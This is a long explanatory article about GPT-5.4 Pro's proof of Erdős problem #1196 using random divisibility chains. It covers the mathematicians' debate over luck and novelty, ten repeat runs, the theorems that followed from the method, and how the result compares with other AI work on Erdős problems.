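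Bessis's concern is hard to dispute for mathematics in general, but it applies less well to #1196. The proof was short, Lichtman could see the idea in the raw output within an hour, and he and Tao both say it changed how they think about the subject. Bessis says mathematicians should want this kind of benefit from a proof. Still, people had to recognise the idea's value, explain it and connect it to other work. If AI produces proofs faster than people can do this, most of those proofs could turn out as Bessis fears.

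### Where they disagree

Lichtman and Tao both thought the earlier work had started in the wrong place, but they explained the model's success differently. Lichtman's comparison with chess suggests that the model did well because it was free of human habits. If so, it should usually solve this problem. Tao at first thought the model had been lucky to find the one approach that worked, in which case most attempts should fail. Running the model on the problem repeatedly can help decide between these explanations.

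They also differ on how new the idea was. Lichtman called it a new opening, and Bubeck took the result as evidence that models can go beyond what they have read. Tao pointed to hints in earlier work and to the Mertens chain, which mathematicians had used for decades without naming it. All three could agree that the ingredients were old, so they disagree about how much credit a new combination deserves.

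Lichtman was more hopeful than Tao that the idea would be fruitful. He had felt since graduate school that the problems about primitive sets belonged together, and he told Scientific American that the new method was confirming this. Tao wanted to wait and see. Further theorems would support Lichtman's view, but they would answer Bessis only if people also learned something from them.

The ranking of #1196 among AI results changed within weeks. In its description of the programme More or Less, the BBC calls #1196 the first AI solution "to raise eyebrows" among mathematicians. Bubeck's and Litt's comments appeared in print on 21 May, the day after OpenAI announced its result on unit distances. The Cambridge mathematician Tim Gowers wrote that he would not have hesitated to recommend the unit distance paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, and that no earlier AI proof had come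 close to that standard. By August, Quanta Magazine was calling the unit distance result the first historically significant proof by an AI model, and #1196 one of Price and Barreto's "more significant results".

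## Was the proof luck, and was the idea new?

Tao called the model lucky for a mathematical reason. Forum participants had worked out invariant weights for several chains that resemble the von Mangoldt chain, and every one except ν depended awkwardly on the prime factors of n. If only one chain worked, the model had either found a good reason to choose it or tried many others first. Tao wanted to see its reasoning to find out which.

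### The reasoning summary

ChatGPT shows users a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full record. The summary for Price's chat was 55 pages long.

Tao read the summary and found that the model had turned early to the right kind of argument. It tried to control primitive sets with a random chain that passes through each number with a chosen probability, as in the LYM inequality and Sperner's older theorem, which follows from it. About halfway through, the model seemed to drop this idea. It tried quite different approaches and at one point searched for counterexamples to the conjecture. It then returned to random chains, but with weights closer to those of the Mertens chain than to ν. The von Mangoldt function does not appear in the summary.

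Tao called the whole process chaotic, with many dead ends, and added that many mathematicians' early attempts at a problem would probably look similar.

The final answer depends on the von Mangoldt function, so the model must have introduced it at some point in those 80 minutes. The summary omits this step, the most important one, as a participant on Bloom's site also noted. It may omit failed attempts too, so we can't tell from it how many similar chains the model tested.

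Another participant pointed out a commercial reason for hiding the full record. A competitor could use it to train its own model, a practice known as distillation. But mathematicians lose something when the record is hidden. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay based on a lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians, observes that authors help others absorb a proof by describing their insights and false starts. He writes that AI tools are opaque about how they reach a solution, especially when their inner workings are a corporate secret.

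The user who continued Price's chat on 17 April tried to recover the missing step by questioning GPT-5.4 Pro about its own solution. GPT-5.4 Thinking wrote the questions and later summarised the answers. According to that summary, the answers did not show when the von Mangoldt function first came up, but they gave a reason why the model had kept the idea. Each doubt about it had led to a small check, which the idea passed: the probabilities added up correctly, a chain could meet a primitive set only once, and the starting mass stayed under control. Rival ideas kept meeting the same obstacle after every repair, most clearly an approach that used only primes and was based on the smallest prime factor.

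This explanation is plausible, but a model can give a plausible account of its earlier reasoning even when that account is false. According to GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI's research is evidence that such questioning can bring out unstated reasoning, especially if the model still has access to its hidden record, though the result would still not be fully faithful.

Tao found the log somewhat helpful but inconclusive on the points that mattered most. He wanted to know where the von Mangoldt chain first appeared and why the model kept it when it abandoned so many other ideas. Solving a problem takes both a good idea and a way to discard bad ones, and he saw almost no sign of that filtering in the summary.

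Another participant took a different approach and tried to rediscover the chain with GPT-5.4 Thinking. Suppose that a chain moves from n to n/q with probability w(q)/C(n), where w is an unknown function and C(n) is the sum of w over the divisors of n. The weight 1/(n log n) is sub-invariant for this chain if

log n · (the sum of w(q)/(q log(nq) C(nq)) over all q) ≤ 1.

The denominator already contains log(nq), so the obvious simplification is to set C(nq) = log(nq). GPT-5.4 Thinking strongly favoured this choice, writing that otherwise the sum "has no reason to simplify".

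After that, w is fully determined, because its values over the divisors of n must add up to log n for every n. Taking n = 1 gives w(1) = 0, and then n = 2 and n = 3 give w(2) = log 2 and w(3) = log 3. For n = 4 the total must be log 4, so w(4) = log 2. For n = 6, w(2) + w(3) already equals log 6, so w(6) = 0. Continuing in this way produces the von Mangoldt function.

The participant admitted that these reasons were rather ad hoc, and nobody knows whether GPT-5.4 Pro reasoned this way. But the derivation needs only one fairly natural guess. Someone who has decided to look for a random chain with these weights could reach the von Mangoldt function without searching through many alternatives.

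### Survivor bias

Tao also considered that the model may have had no coherent strategy. In a comment that heise online attributes to him, he warned of survivor bias, the mistake of drawing conclusions only from the cases that succeeded. Thousands of attempts on Erdős problems will produce a few proofs even if the search is little better than "throwing things repeatedly at the wall".

He had made a similar point before anyone knew of Price's proof. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), published on the day of Price's session, quotes him describing "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

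This objection still applies even though Price needed only one prompt. If many people each try many problems once, some will succeed on the first attempt, and those are the people we hear about. Price had been working through batches of problems with Barreto since December.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom call announced AI solutions "a numerator without a denominator". Their benchmark, run by the research group Epoch AI, supplies the denominator by fixing 68 open problems in advance. According to Epoch AI, each model gets one attempt per problem, with a $300 budget and a 72-hour limit. The group also publishes the full transcript, including the model's reasoning, for some of its own successful attempts. Tao had no such transcript for #1196.

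In April he proposed a much smaller experiment, which was to run the model on #1196 several more times without internet access and see how often it succeeded and whether its reasoning looked different. He asked anyone who did this to announce it beforehand and commit to reporting the results, whatever they were.

### Ten more runs

Arb Research then sent Tao ten separate runs of GPT-5.4 Pro on #1196. Each run included a request not to search the internet, as Price's prompt had. Gavin Leech of Arb Research later supplied the running times, and a forum participant posted them with the length of each answer:

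| Run | Time | Length of answer (bytes) | Claimed a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 min 11 s | 6,826 | No |
| 2 | 58 min 55 s | 5,477 | Yes |
| 3 | 57 min 4 s | 4,318 | Yes |
| 4 | 52 min 10 s | 4,502 | Yes |
| 5 | 53 min 23 s | 4,060 | Yes |
| 6 | 47 min 23 s | 4,920 | Yes |
| 7 | 67 min 27 s | 4,933 | Yes |
| 8 | 2 min 11 s | 8,780 | No |
| 9 | 37 min 36 s | 5,919 | Yes |
| 10 | 62 min 37 s | 5,279 | Yes |

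Eight runs ended with a claimed proof. In the other two, the model only rated the conjecture as plausible, and those two answers were the longest. One of them, run 8, stopped after about two minutes. Leech thought this might have been a bug but wasn't sure. That leaves run 1 as the only clear case in which the model worked on the problem at length and failed.

The eight successful runs averaged about 55 minutes, and all were faster than Price's, so his result did not depend on an unusually long run.

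The Decoder reported a success rate of one to two per cent for earlier AI attempts on Erdős problems. If the model had a two per cent chance of solving this problem on each run, the chance of at least eight successes in ten would be about one in a trillion. Ten runs are too few to measure the model's success rate precisely, and the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 44 to 97 per cent. But even 44 per cent is far too high for Price's success to count as a fluke.

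The random chain in Price's proof was typical of the runs. Almost all of them constructed one with suitable probabilities of passing through each number, and many used the name "Lubell method" for this. None highlighted the von Mangoldt chain or included any mention of flows through a network. Several proved the inequality for ν, which is sharper than the result from Price's run.

The random clocks that led people to the zeta process came from runs 4 and 7. Several answers used clocks with a slightly different schedule from the joint paper's. The chain in those answers doesn't skip layers, so it passes through numbers slightly more often, but its probabilities depend a little on each number's prime factors.

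The model therefore took the same first step almost every time, and it took that step early in Price's run too. The von Mangoldt chain featured prominently in only one run in eleven, but some of the other runs were closer to it than they looked, because the zeta process moves downwards with the von Mangoldt probabilities.

After reading the ten answers, Tao no longer thought there was only one workable approach. He wrote that several natural approaches made the problem "actually quite tractable". Another participant saw the variety as a good sign for a discovery, and argued that a model was unlikely to find a completely new approach by luck because there are too many possibilities. The repeat runs support this argument for #1196. It is less convincing in general, because some problems have only a few sensible first moves, and a model that tries them all will sometimes succeed.

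### How far the repeat runs can be trusted

Tao counted eight claimed proofs, based on what he called a quick reading. Alexeev and colleagues later referred to several of the answers as proofs of the theorem, and extracted from them a random process that leads to a correct proof. This is good evidence that several of the eight are correct, but not that all of them are.

Price's solution was public by the time of the runs. The model's training data ended in August 2025, before the solution appeared, so the solution could have reached the model only through a search. Tao had suggested turning off internet access, but Arb Research only asked the model not to search, which is a weaker safeguard.

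It is unlikely that the runs succeeded because of a search, even though the formula for ν was already on the forum when several of them arrived at the same inequality. Forum participants had derived ν from the von Mangoldt chain. A model that copied from the discussion would probably have copied the chain too, but it appeared in none of the runs. The clock construction was also new to the forum when Tao read the answers.

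The experiment did not fully meet Tao's request, because the thread contains no announcement of the runs before their results. Reporting both failures partly makes up for this.

Arb Research tested #1196 because GPT-5.4 Pro had already solved it, so repeating the test can't remove the bias in the choice of problem. The ten runs show that the model usually solves this problem, but not how many comparable problems it would fail on. Tao's warning about survivor bias therefore still applies to any general claim about the model's ability, even though survivor bias no longer explains Price's result.

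The high success rate also suggests that few people had given the model this question before Price did. OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 Pro only 39 days earlier. If dozens of people had tried #1196 in that time, several should have found a proof, unless their prompts made one less likely or they never had the answers checked.

### Why similar chains fail

Before the ten runs, Will Sawin replied to Tao that the success of the von Mangoldt chain was "not exactly luck". The chance of moving from nq to n depends on q and on the size of n, but not on which primes divide n, so an invariant weight can also be independent of n's prime factors.

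In the chain that removes one prime at a time, that chance does depend on the prime factors of n. For example, from 2ᵏ⁺¹ the chain always moves to 2ᵏ, because 2 is the only prime it can remove. When k is large, the weight 1/(n log n) at 2ᵏ⁺¹ is nearly half the weight at 2ᵏ, and all of it contributes to the total entering 2ᵏ. The products of 2ᵏ with odd primes together contribute nearly the full weight at 2ᵏ. The total is about one and a half times the weight at 2ᵏ, so 1/(n log n) is not sub-invariant and the short proof fails.

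The von Mangoldt chain avoids this by allowing jumps. From 2ᵏ⁺¹ it moves to each smaller power of 2, including 1, with probability 1/(k + 1), so very little of the mass at 2ᵏ⁺¹ lands on 2ᵏ.

Barreto also worked out what happens if the von Mangoldt chain starts only from squarefree numbers, those not divisible by the square of any prime. The formula he found again depends on a number's prime factors. If p is a large prime, the weight at n = 2p is about twice 1/(n log n), and the weight at n = 6p is about three times 1/(n log n). Numbers that aren't squarefree, such as 12, get no weight, so the formula can't prove anything about primitive sets that contain them.

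Sawin noticed that this second weight is also invariant for the ordinary von Mangoldt chain, because every divisor of a squarefree number is squarefree. A chain can have many invariant weights, since one can place mass on very large numbers in almost any pattern and let it flow down, and some features of the pattern will survive. The mass therefore has to start in the right places, even with the right chain.

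Sawin argued that the factors 1/m! in Barreto's weight come from how Barreto obtained an explicit formula, not from the one-prime chain itself. Tao expected a better weight to exist because the large prime factors of a typical large number each appear only once, so the two chains behave almost identically on such numbers.

Sawin also explained that a bad weight is hard to compensate for. The bound it gives depends on the smallest ratio between the weight and 1/(n log n) in the range. With the factors 1/m!, this ratio can be arbitrarily small, so the weight gives no bound for primitive sets in general. Finding a good weight is nearly the dual of the original problem, so the best bound from a weight should roughly match the largest possible Erdős sum. That may leave little room for a cleverer argument to make up for a bad weight.

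Alexeev and colleagues later repaired a one-prime chain by changing its probabilities. They multiplied the chance of removing each prime p by p/(p − 2), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1, and proved that 1/(n log n) is sub-invariant for the new chain on the odd numbers. The correction doesn't work for p = 2, because it would require dividing by zero. So other chains similar to the von Mangoldt chain also work, though they are harder to find and use.

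Tao called the smoothness of ν "a minor miracle" compared with what he had found in his paper on the Collatz problem, which asks whether repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd n by 3n + 1 always leads to 1. The nearly invariant weight he constructed there depended on the arithmetic of n in a complicated way involving powers of 3, and he blamed this for most of that paper's difficulty.

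Sawin still suspected that the model had needed some luck to find the chain, because AI did not yet perform well enough on similar problems for him to expect it to succeed reliably. He wrote this before the results of the ten runs were available.

### What was already known

Most of the proof's ingredients were old. Sperner's theorem dates from 1928, and the LYM inequality was complete by 1966. The identity that the values of Λ over the divisors of n add up to log n restates the fact that every number has a unique factorisation into primes.

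Stanley's theorem, which guarantees that random chains can prove any valid bound, appeared in 1986. For example, the primitive subsets of the numbers 2, 3 and 6 are {2, 3} and the sets with a single member, so the largest Erdős sum is that of {2, 3}, about 1.02. Chains prove this bound with a mass of 0.721 on the chain 2, 6 and a mass of 0.303 on the chain 3, 6. The numbers 2 and 3 then have exactly the required mass, 6 has more than enough, and the total mass equals the bound.

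For finite collections like this one, the general result follows from linear programming duality: if a bound holds for every primitive set, then one suitable distribution of chains exists. For forty years, anyone who applied Stanley's theorem to #1196 could therefore have known that, if the conjecture is true, a proof by random chains must exist.

Arratia, Andrew Barbour and others had studied the random numbers of the zeta process one value of s at a time, and used them to compare the prime factors of large numbers with a random process that repeatedly breaks pieces off a stick. Tao identified the link between different values of s as the new part. The technique of spacing out a chain's steps with random waiting times seems to go back to a 1968 paper by Athreya and Karlin, which an AI search found.

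Random division had also appeared unnoticed in other parts of number theory. Tao recognised that an identity named after Olivier Ramaré, which mathematicians use to study certain functions over short intervals, involves a process that removes one of a number's distinct prime factors at random. He concluded that such processes are "secretly present in quite a lot of the analytic number theory literature".

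A published result had already given reason to doubt the usual approach. In 2022, Lichtman showed that e^γ is the correct limit for the wider class of sets to which Erdős's argument applies. Alexeev and colleagues remark that, in retrospect, this helps explain why abandoning the Mertens chain is useful.

### What was missing

The literature lacked a way to choose the chains. Stanley's theorem allows any distribution over all divisibility chains, which is far too large a space to search. A Markov chain reduces the task to finding one rule for moving from a number to one of its divisors. Tao writes in his blog post that earlier work had not explicitly recognised how well such chains suit this problem. He calls the switch from the Mertens chain to the von Mangoldt chain the "key innovation" of the AI-assisted proofs.

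Other accounts describe the same new step. Scientific American reported that the formula was well known in related areas but that nobody had thought to apply it to this type of question. According to The Decoder, Barreto called the Markov chain technique a creative step that people had overlooked. Barreto had an interest in the claim because he was about to join OpenAI, but Tao, who raised most of the doubts about the model's reasoning, identified the same step.

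The size of the step is harder to judge. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas in new ways, and that even famous problems may be solved by a small change to a known method. In the joint paper's terms, the solution to #1196 looks like such a change, because it replaces one rule for dividing n with another.

But the Markov chain language came after the proof. Before April 2026, the published arguments sorted numbers into families by their largest prime factor, and nobody described this as a Markov chain with a replaceable rule. The change looks small only because people later rewrote the older arguments to fit the new one.

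The ten repeat runs are a better reason for modesty about the idea. GPT-5.4 Pro used the Lubell method in almost all of them, so the connection was apparently not remote for a system trained on both combinatorics and number theory. The runs rule out luck, but they also make the first step look less inventive, even though it was new to the study of primitive sets.

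## What else the method has proved

By the time the joint paper appeared, Alexeev and colleagues had used random divisibility chains to prove five more theorems. Three had been open conjectures, and the other two already had longer proofs.

| Theorem | What it says | Open before? | First proof by this method |
|---|---|---|---|
| #1217 | A set that fills a share Δ of the log log scale contains an infinite divisibility chain with about Δ · log log x members up to x, or more, for infinitely many x | Yes, since 1966 | GPT-5.4 Pro on its own |
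| #164 | No primitive set has a larger Erdős sum than the primes | No, Lichtman proved it in 2022 | People supplied the chain and suggested two key inequalities, and GPT-5.4 Pro assisted |
| Odd Banks–Martin | Among primitive sets of numbers with at least k prime factors, all from a given set of odd primes, the numbers with exactly k have the largest Erdős sum | Yes | People, assisted by an early version of GPT-5.5 Pro |
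| 2 is Erdős strong | No primitive set of even numbers has a larger Erdős sum than {2} | Yes | People, with help from GPT-5.4 Pro |
| Ahlswede–Khachatrian–Sárközy | The reciprocals of a primitive set's members between y/x and y add up to at most a constant times log x/√(log log x) | No, proved in 2004 | No model credited |

A model proved only one of the five, #1217, by itself. In his blog post, Tao describes some of the other work as a hybrid, in which people suggested a key inequality and AI tools quickly tested it numerically or even proved it. Five of the paper's remarks began as suggestions from GPT, and the authors discarded several other suggestions.

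One of these remarks extends #1196 from primitive sets to any set A in which no divisibility chain has more than h members. The members of A that no other member divides form a primitive set. Removing them and repeating the step uses up A in at most h rounds, so the bound is h times the bound for a primitive set. Another remark covers sets whose members share no prime factor with a fixed number. For numbers that end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, which share no prime factor with 10, the limit falls from 1 to 0.4, the proportion of all numbers with those endings.

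### A shorter proof of #164

To prove that no primitive set has a larger Erdős sum than the primes, one can start a mass of 1/(p log p) at each prime p and let it move from each number to larger multiples of that number. The total mass is the sum for the primes, about 1.6366. If a mass of w(n) = 1/(n log n) passes through every composite number n, the theorem follows, because no path meets a primitive set twice.

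To arrange this, the proof first uses a downward chain that must end at a prime to determine where the mass at each composite number comes from. The von Mangoldt chain nearly meets this requirement, but from 8 it moves to 4, 2 or 1 with probability 1/3 each, and a move to 1 skips the primes. In the upward direction, a third of the mass at 8 would come from the number 1. That mass would have to be added to the mass at the primes, making the bound too large.

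Alexeev and colleagues repair the chain by redirecting steps that would reach 1 to the prime instead. From 8, the new chain moves to 4 with probability 1/3 and to 2 with probability 2/3. Only powers of a single prime need this repair, since a number with two different prime factors cannot reach 1 in one step.

Primes now receive more mass than before, so the authors have to check again that w is sub-invariant. The extra mass that reaches p from pᵏ is 1/(k²pᵏ⁻¹) of w(p). For p = 2 these fractions are 1/8, 1/36, 1/128 and so on, adding up to about 0.164. The original chain delivers at most 65% of w(2), so the repaired one delivers at most 81%. For larger primes, the extra mass as a share of w(p) shrinks roughly like 1/p, while the share the original chain leaves unused shrinks only like 1/log p. At p = 101 the extra mass is at most 0.25% of w(p), and the original chain leaves about 7% unused.

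The upward chain is the repaired chain in reverse, so every composite n receives exactly w(n). For example, w(6) is about 0.0930, of which 0.0570 comes from 2 and 0.0360 from 3. Sub-invariance guarantees that no number sends out more mass than it holds, and any leftover mass stops there.

This completes the proof. Unlike Lichtman's 2022 argument, it doesn't need estimates for the second-largest prime factor or separate treatment of sets without 2. It also shows that, for any collection of primes, no primitive set built only from those primes has a larger sum than the collection itself.

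Alexeev and colleagues prove that 2 is Erdős strong, the case Lichtman's proof had left open. They take a primitive set of even numbers and divide every member by 2. The resulting set is still primitive but may contain odd numbers, and the weight to control becomes 1/(n log 2n). All the mass starts at 1, where this weight is 1/log 2. Every downward path of the von Mangoldt chain ends at 1, so jumps cause no problem here and the chain needs no modification. The bound for the divided set is 1/log 2, and halving it gives 0.7213, the sum for {2}.

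A modified version of this argument shows that the odd primes are Erdős strong too, which gives another proof of #164. Boris Alexeev formalised both proofs of #164 in Lean with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, using flows instead of Markov chains. According to the paper, Alexeev's files also cover the theorem about the prime 2. Counting #1196, three of the six main theorems have Lean proofs, one more than Tao reported in his blog post.

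### Why Banks–Martin needs odd primes

For the Banks–Martin theorem, the mass starts on the layer of numbers with exactly k prime factors, and the downward chain must not skip that layer. With k = 2, the von Mangoldt chain can divide 45 by 9 and land on 5, skipping both 9 and 15. Redirecting a few powers is no longer enough, so the proof uses the corrected one-prime chain, which multiplies the chance of removing p by p/(p − 2).

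The correction favours small primes. From 45 = 3·3·5, the chance of removing a 3 rises from 58% to 71%.

The proof that w is sub-invariant for this chain splits the arriving mass in two. The chance of moving from mp down to m is proportional to the number of times p divides mp, which is one more than the number of times it divides m. The repeated factors give one part of the mass and the "one more" gives the other. Let L be log m, and let λ be the same logarithm with each prime's contribution multiplied by p/(p − 2). As fractions of w(m), the two parts are at most

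1/2 − L/(2λ) and 1/2 + L/(2λ),

which add up to 1. The second estimate depends on an inequality for a sum over all odd primes. ChatGPT's numerical experiments guided its proof, and the last step is a routine computer check with interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors.

No choice of factor could extend the theorem to include the prime 2, because the theorem would then be false. The numbers with exactly seven prime factors are a counterexample. They form a primitive set, and each has at least six prime factors, but their Erdős sum is larger than that of the numbers with exactly six.

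In November 2026 Padhi explained this difference with generating functions, which combine the sums for all k into one function of a variable z. The main correction to the limiting value is roughly 1/2ᵏ in size and depends on how the function behaves at z = 2. Each allowed prime p makes the function infinite at z = p. If the smallest allowed prime is 3, the function is finite at z = 2, and the sum over odd numbers exceeds 1/2 by about 0.156/2ᵏ. If 2 is allowed, the function is infinite at z = 2, which produces the extra factor k² in the formula for all numbers. The correction in that formula is negative.

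The Banks–Martin theorem already implies that the sums never increase with k for any set of odd primes, since the numbers with k + 1 prime factors form a primitive set whose members all have at least k prime factors. Unlike the chains, Padhi's approach gives the rate for sets that leave out few primes. Padhi left open the general case where 2 is one of several allowed primes and others are missing.

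### From an average to one infinite chain

Problem #1217 asks how often a chain can meet a large set. The size of the set, Δ, is the upper limit (limsup), as x grows, of its Erdős sum up to x divided by log log x. For the odd numbers, Δ is 1/2.

In 1966 Erdős and colleagues proved that a large enough set contains an infinite chain that, for infinitely many x, has more than some constant times log log x members up to x. The new theorem shows that the constant can be arbitrarily close to Δ, and it assumes less about the set than the original conjecture.

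No larger constant works for every set. Almost all numbers n have close to log log n prime factors, so the set of n with at most 1.01 · log log n prime factors contains almost all numbers and has Δ = 1. Each step up a chain adds at least one prime factor, so a chain in this set has at most about 1.01 · log log x members up to x. The same argument works with any number above 1 in place of 1.01.

The proof starts the upward von Mangoldt chain at 1 and uses the exactly invariant weight ν. The chain passes through each n with probability ν(n), which is close to 1/(n log n). Adding these probabilities over the members of A up to x gives the average number of members the chain meets. For suitable x, this average is about Δ · log log x, and at least one chain must meet at least the average number.

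This argument works for one x at a time, but different values of x may need different chains. Suppose that at the j-th suitable value of x, the random chain met j² times the expected number of members with probability 1/j², and none otherwise. The average would be correct at every such x. But the probabilities 1/j² have a finite sum, so almost every chain would meet members at only finitely many of these values, and no single chain would have to work for infinitely many x.

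Alexeev and colleagues rule this out by bounding the average of the square of the count. The square is the number of pairs of members on the same chain. If n is on the chain, the number of earlier members is at most the number of prime factors of n, which is typically about log log n. The average number of pairs is therefore at most a constant times (log log x)². If the count is divided by log log x, the average of its square stays bounded, whereas in the imagined case it would grow like j².

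With this bound, the reverse Fatou lemma, a standard result, allows the average and the limit to be swapped. The long-run value reached by a random chain is therefore at least Δ on average. So at least one infinite chain reaches Δ, and its members that lie in A form the required chain. Jumps don't affect this proof either, because it uses only the probability of passing through each number.

### Other chains and other orders

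The proof of the Ahlswede–Khachatrian–Sárközy inequality uses a random chain that doesn't involve the von Mangoldt function. The chain starts from a number with no prime factor below x and repeatedly multiplies it by random powers of primes up to x. If n is a starting number times k of these powers, the chain can reach n by multiplying in any of k! orders, so its probability of reaching n contains the factor k!/Zᵏ, where Z is about log log x. This factor is smallest when k is near Z, where it is about √(2πZ)/log x. The factor is therefore at least this large for every n, up to constants, and the inequality follows.

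The method loses some precision in this case. For the members of a primitive set up to x, mathematicians already knew that the best constant in front of log x/√(log log x) is 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399, but Alexeev and colleagues report that they could not recover this constant.

Przemek Chojecki, who is not one of the eight authors, used GPT-5.4 and similar methods to answer another question on Bloom's site. In the site's wording, which *Problem #858* reproduces, A is a set of whole numbers up to N. It may not contain two numbers a and at if every prime factor of t is larger than a. So 3 and 15 cannot both belong to A, but 3 and 6 can. The question asks how large the sum of 1/n over A can be, as a fraction of log N. (The joint paper prints the condition with N in place of a, which would exclude almost nothing.)

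All the numbers between √N and N satisfy the condition, because t is larger than a, so at is larger than N whenever a is larger than √N. Their reciprocals add up to about half of log N, which already refutes the statement in *Problem #858* that the largest possible fraction tends to zero. Chojecki found that the largest possible fraction tends to an explicit constant of about 0.618.

Chains can be used here because the forbidden relation is still an order. If a is related to b and b to c, then a is related to c, since every prime factor of c/a is larger than a. The set A can therefore contain at most one number from any chain in this order, just as a primitive set can contain at most one from any chain under ordinary divisibility. This result is better evidence that the idea is fruitful than another theorem from the original group would be, although Chojecki also had help from a model.

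Will Sawin observed that the results carry over to polynomials whose coefficients come from a finite number system. Irreducible polynomials replace primes, and the degree replaces the logarithm, because the degrees of a polynomial's factors add up to its own degree.

Ofir Gorodetsky did the same for permutations, which split into cycles. One permutation lies below another if deleting cycles and relabelling the remaining elements turns the larger into the smaller. The cycle lengths add up to the number of elements, so the natural counterpart of the von Mangoldt rule deletes each cycle with probability equal to its share of the elements. For a permutation of five elements with cycles of length 3 and 2, it deletes the longer cycle with probability 3/5.

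### The zeta process

In the zeta process, a random whole number loses prime factors as a parameter s rises from just above 1, and independent random clocks determine when it loses them. Each prime p has an infinite row of clocks, each set to a random time that is at least s with probability 1/pˢ. At time s, the exponent of p in the number is how many clocks come before the first one set earlier than s.

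Suppose that the clocks for 2 show 1.4, 2.3 and 0.6, those for 3 show 1.7 and 0.9, those for 5 show 1.2 and 0.5, and the first clock of every other prime shows less than 1. At s = 1.1 the number is 2·2·3·5 = 60. It drops to 12 when s passes 1.2, to 3 when s passes 1.4, and to 1 when s passes 1.7. The step from 12 to 3 removes both factors of 2 at once, because the second clock no longer counts once the first has run out. Steps like this are the jumps that the authors had to repair in the proofs of #164 and Banks–Martin.

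Tao calls the study of numbers through such life histories the "developmental anatomy of integers". It is more than an attractive description only if people can prove things with it. Participants on Bloom's forum soon tried it on known theorems.

The method has also proved the Hardy–Ramanujan law, that a typical number n has about log log n prime factors. In the zeta process, a number n loses factors at rate log n, which averages about 1/(s − 1) at time s. Adding up this average rate from s onwards gives about log(1/(s − 1)) losses. Since log n is typically of the same size as 1/(s − 1), the number of losses is about log log n. For large numbers, nearly every loss removes a single prime, so this is also roughly the number of prime factors.

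The method also describes the relative sizes of a number's prime factors. When a large n loses the factor q, the ratio log q/log n is almost equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Repeated losses therefore shorten log n like a stick that keeps losing a random fraction of its remaining length. This leads to a weak form of a theorem by Patrick Billingsley, which describes the largest prime factors of a random number in the same way.

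These were sketches of new proofs of old results, for random numbers produced by the zeta process. A further theorem extends them to averages that weight each n by 1/n. The classical theorems weight all numbers up to x equally, and proving that version would take more work. The process also gave another proof of #1217. An earlier proof, posted on that problem's page, had used a close variant of the clocks.

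### Problems that resist it

The method relies on the fact that a divisibility chain contains at most one member of the set, so it cannot use conditions that involve more than two members at once. *On the divisibility properties of sequences of integers*, which Erdős and Sárközi submitted in 1970, mentions sets in which no member divides the product of two others. The primitive set {6, 10, 15} fails this stricter condition, because 6 divides 10·15 = 150. But no divisibility chain contains two of these numbers, so the random-chain argument applies to it as it does to any other primitive set. The bounds for primitive sets still hold under the stricter condition, but improving them with this method would take a further idea.

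The method is also hard to apply to Erdős problem #143, but for a different reason. The problem concerns sets of real numbers, all at least 2, in which no multiple of one member is less than 1 away from another member. For whole numbers, this just means that the set is primitive. The question is whether the sum of 1/(x log x) over the set must still be finite. Alexeev and colleagues listed it as open in May 2026 and said it remained challenging with their techniques because they could see no suitable order from which to build a chain.

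For example, twice 10.4 is 20.8, which is within 1 of 21.5, and three times 21.5 is 64.5, which is within 1 of 65.2. But the multiple of 10.4 nearest to 65.2 is 62.4, which is 2.8 away, so 10.4 and 65.2 may both belong to the set. A path from 65.2 through 21.5 to 10.4 would then meet the set twice, and the bound of 1 on the average number of meetings would no longer hold.

Dimitris Koukoulopoulos, Youness Lamzouri and Lichtman had already proved a weaker statement about #143, that the sum of 1/x over the members up to N grows more slowly than log N. Their approach, which doesn't require an order, used GCD graphs, networks that link numbers that share large common factors.

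## How #1196 compares with other Erdős problems solved by AI

By April 2026, language models had helped answer dozens of Erdős problems, but hardly any of those answers had given mathematicians a method they could reuse.

### Old papers and routine arguments

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, announced in a post that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). GPT-5 had actually found the answers in published papers. Bloom's site listed the problems as open because he hadn't known of those papers. OpenAI faced a backlash, and the post no longer exists, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*.

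The searches were still useful, because old solutions are easy to lose among Erdős's more than 1,000 papers and the responses to them. *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* (Howlett, 2026) reported in February that about 100 problems had moved to the solved list, mostly through literature searches.

New proofs were much rarer. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind ran its model Gemini on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. According to Quanta Magazine, the team solved four, or one in 175, and found forgotten solutions to nine more.

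Price and Barreto's early results followed the same pattern. Their answer to #333 was an old one, and their proof of #728 appeared to be new but looked familiar. Castelvecchi describes some of the pair's first solutions as reworkings of techniques the models had learned from the literature.

Even a new proof may not settle the question Erdős had in mind. In May 2026 a second DeepMind team reported that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 open problems, for a few hundred dollars each. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine formal statements belong to only seven problems, and count four of those as unambiguously resolved.

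Problem #741, one of the doubtful cases, concerns density, the share of whole numbers that a set contains. Some sets have no exact density because this share keeps rising and falling without settling on one value as one counts higher. Mathematicians then use the upper density, which follows the peaks, or the lower density, which follows the troughs. DeepMind's agent disproved the statement for exact density and proved it for upper density. The version for lower density remained open, although Bloom's site now marks the problem as solved.

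### Why Erdős problems suit language models

Most Erdős problems belong to number theory, combinatorics (the study of finite arrangements) or graph theory (the study of networks of points and links). Quanta Magazine reports that language models have had more success in these areas than in others. In May, Bloom told Physics World that, as far as he knew, AI hadn't done anything interesting in category theory, a much more abstract field.

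Bloom's work on the site also made the problems convenient for AI companies, because he had collected them in one place and chosen the most sensible reading wherever Erdős had been vague. Lichtman told Quanta Magazine that the labs realised they could use the collection as a benchmark.

The problems also range from minor puzzles to questions at the centre of a field, so a model only slightly better than the last one can still find something new to solve. Because of this range, the fact that AI solved an Erdős problem is little guide to how hard the problem was. Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the problems AI had solved were obscure, and that people had forgotten them until the site revived interest. The solutions to these problems were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques.

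Proof length also mattered. In May 2026, Castelvecchi reported that the models could produce proofs of at most three or four pages, so an ideal target was an open problem with a short proof that people had missed. Problem #1196 turned out to have such a proof.

### What set #1196 apart

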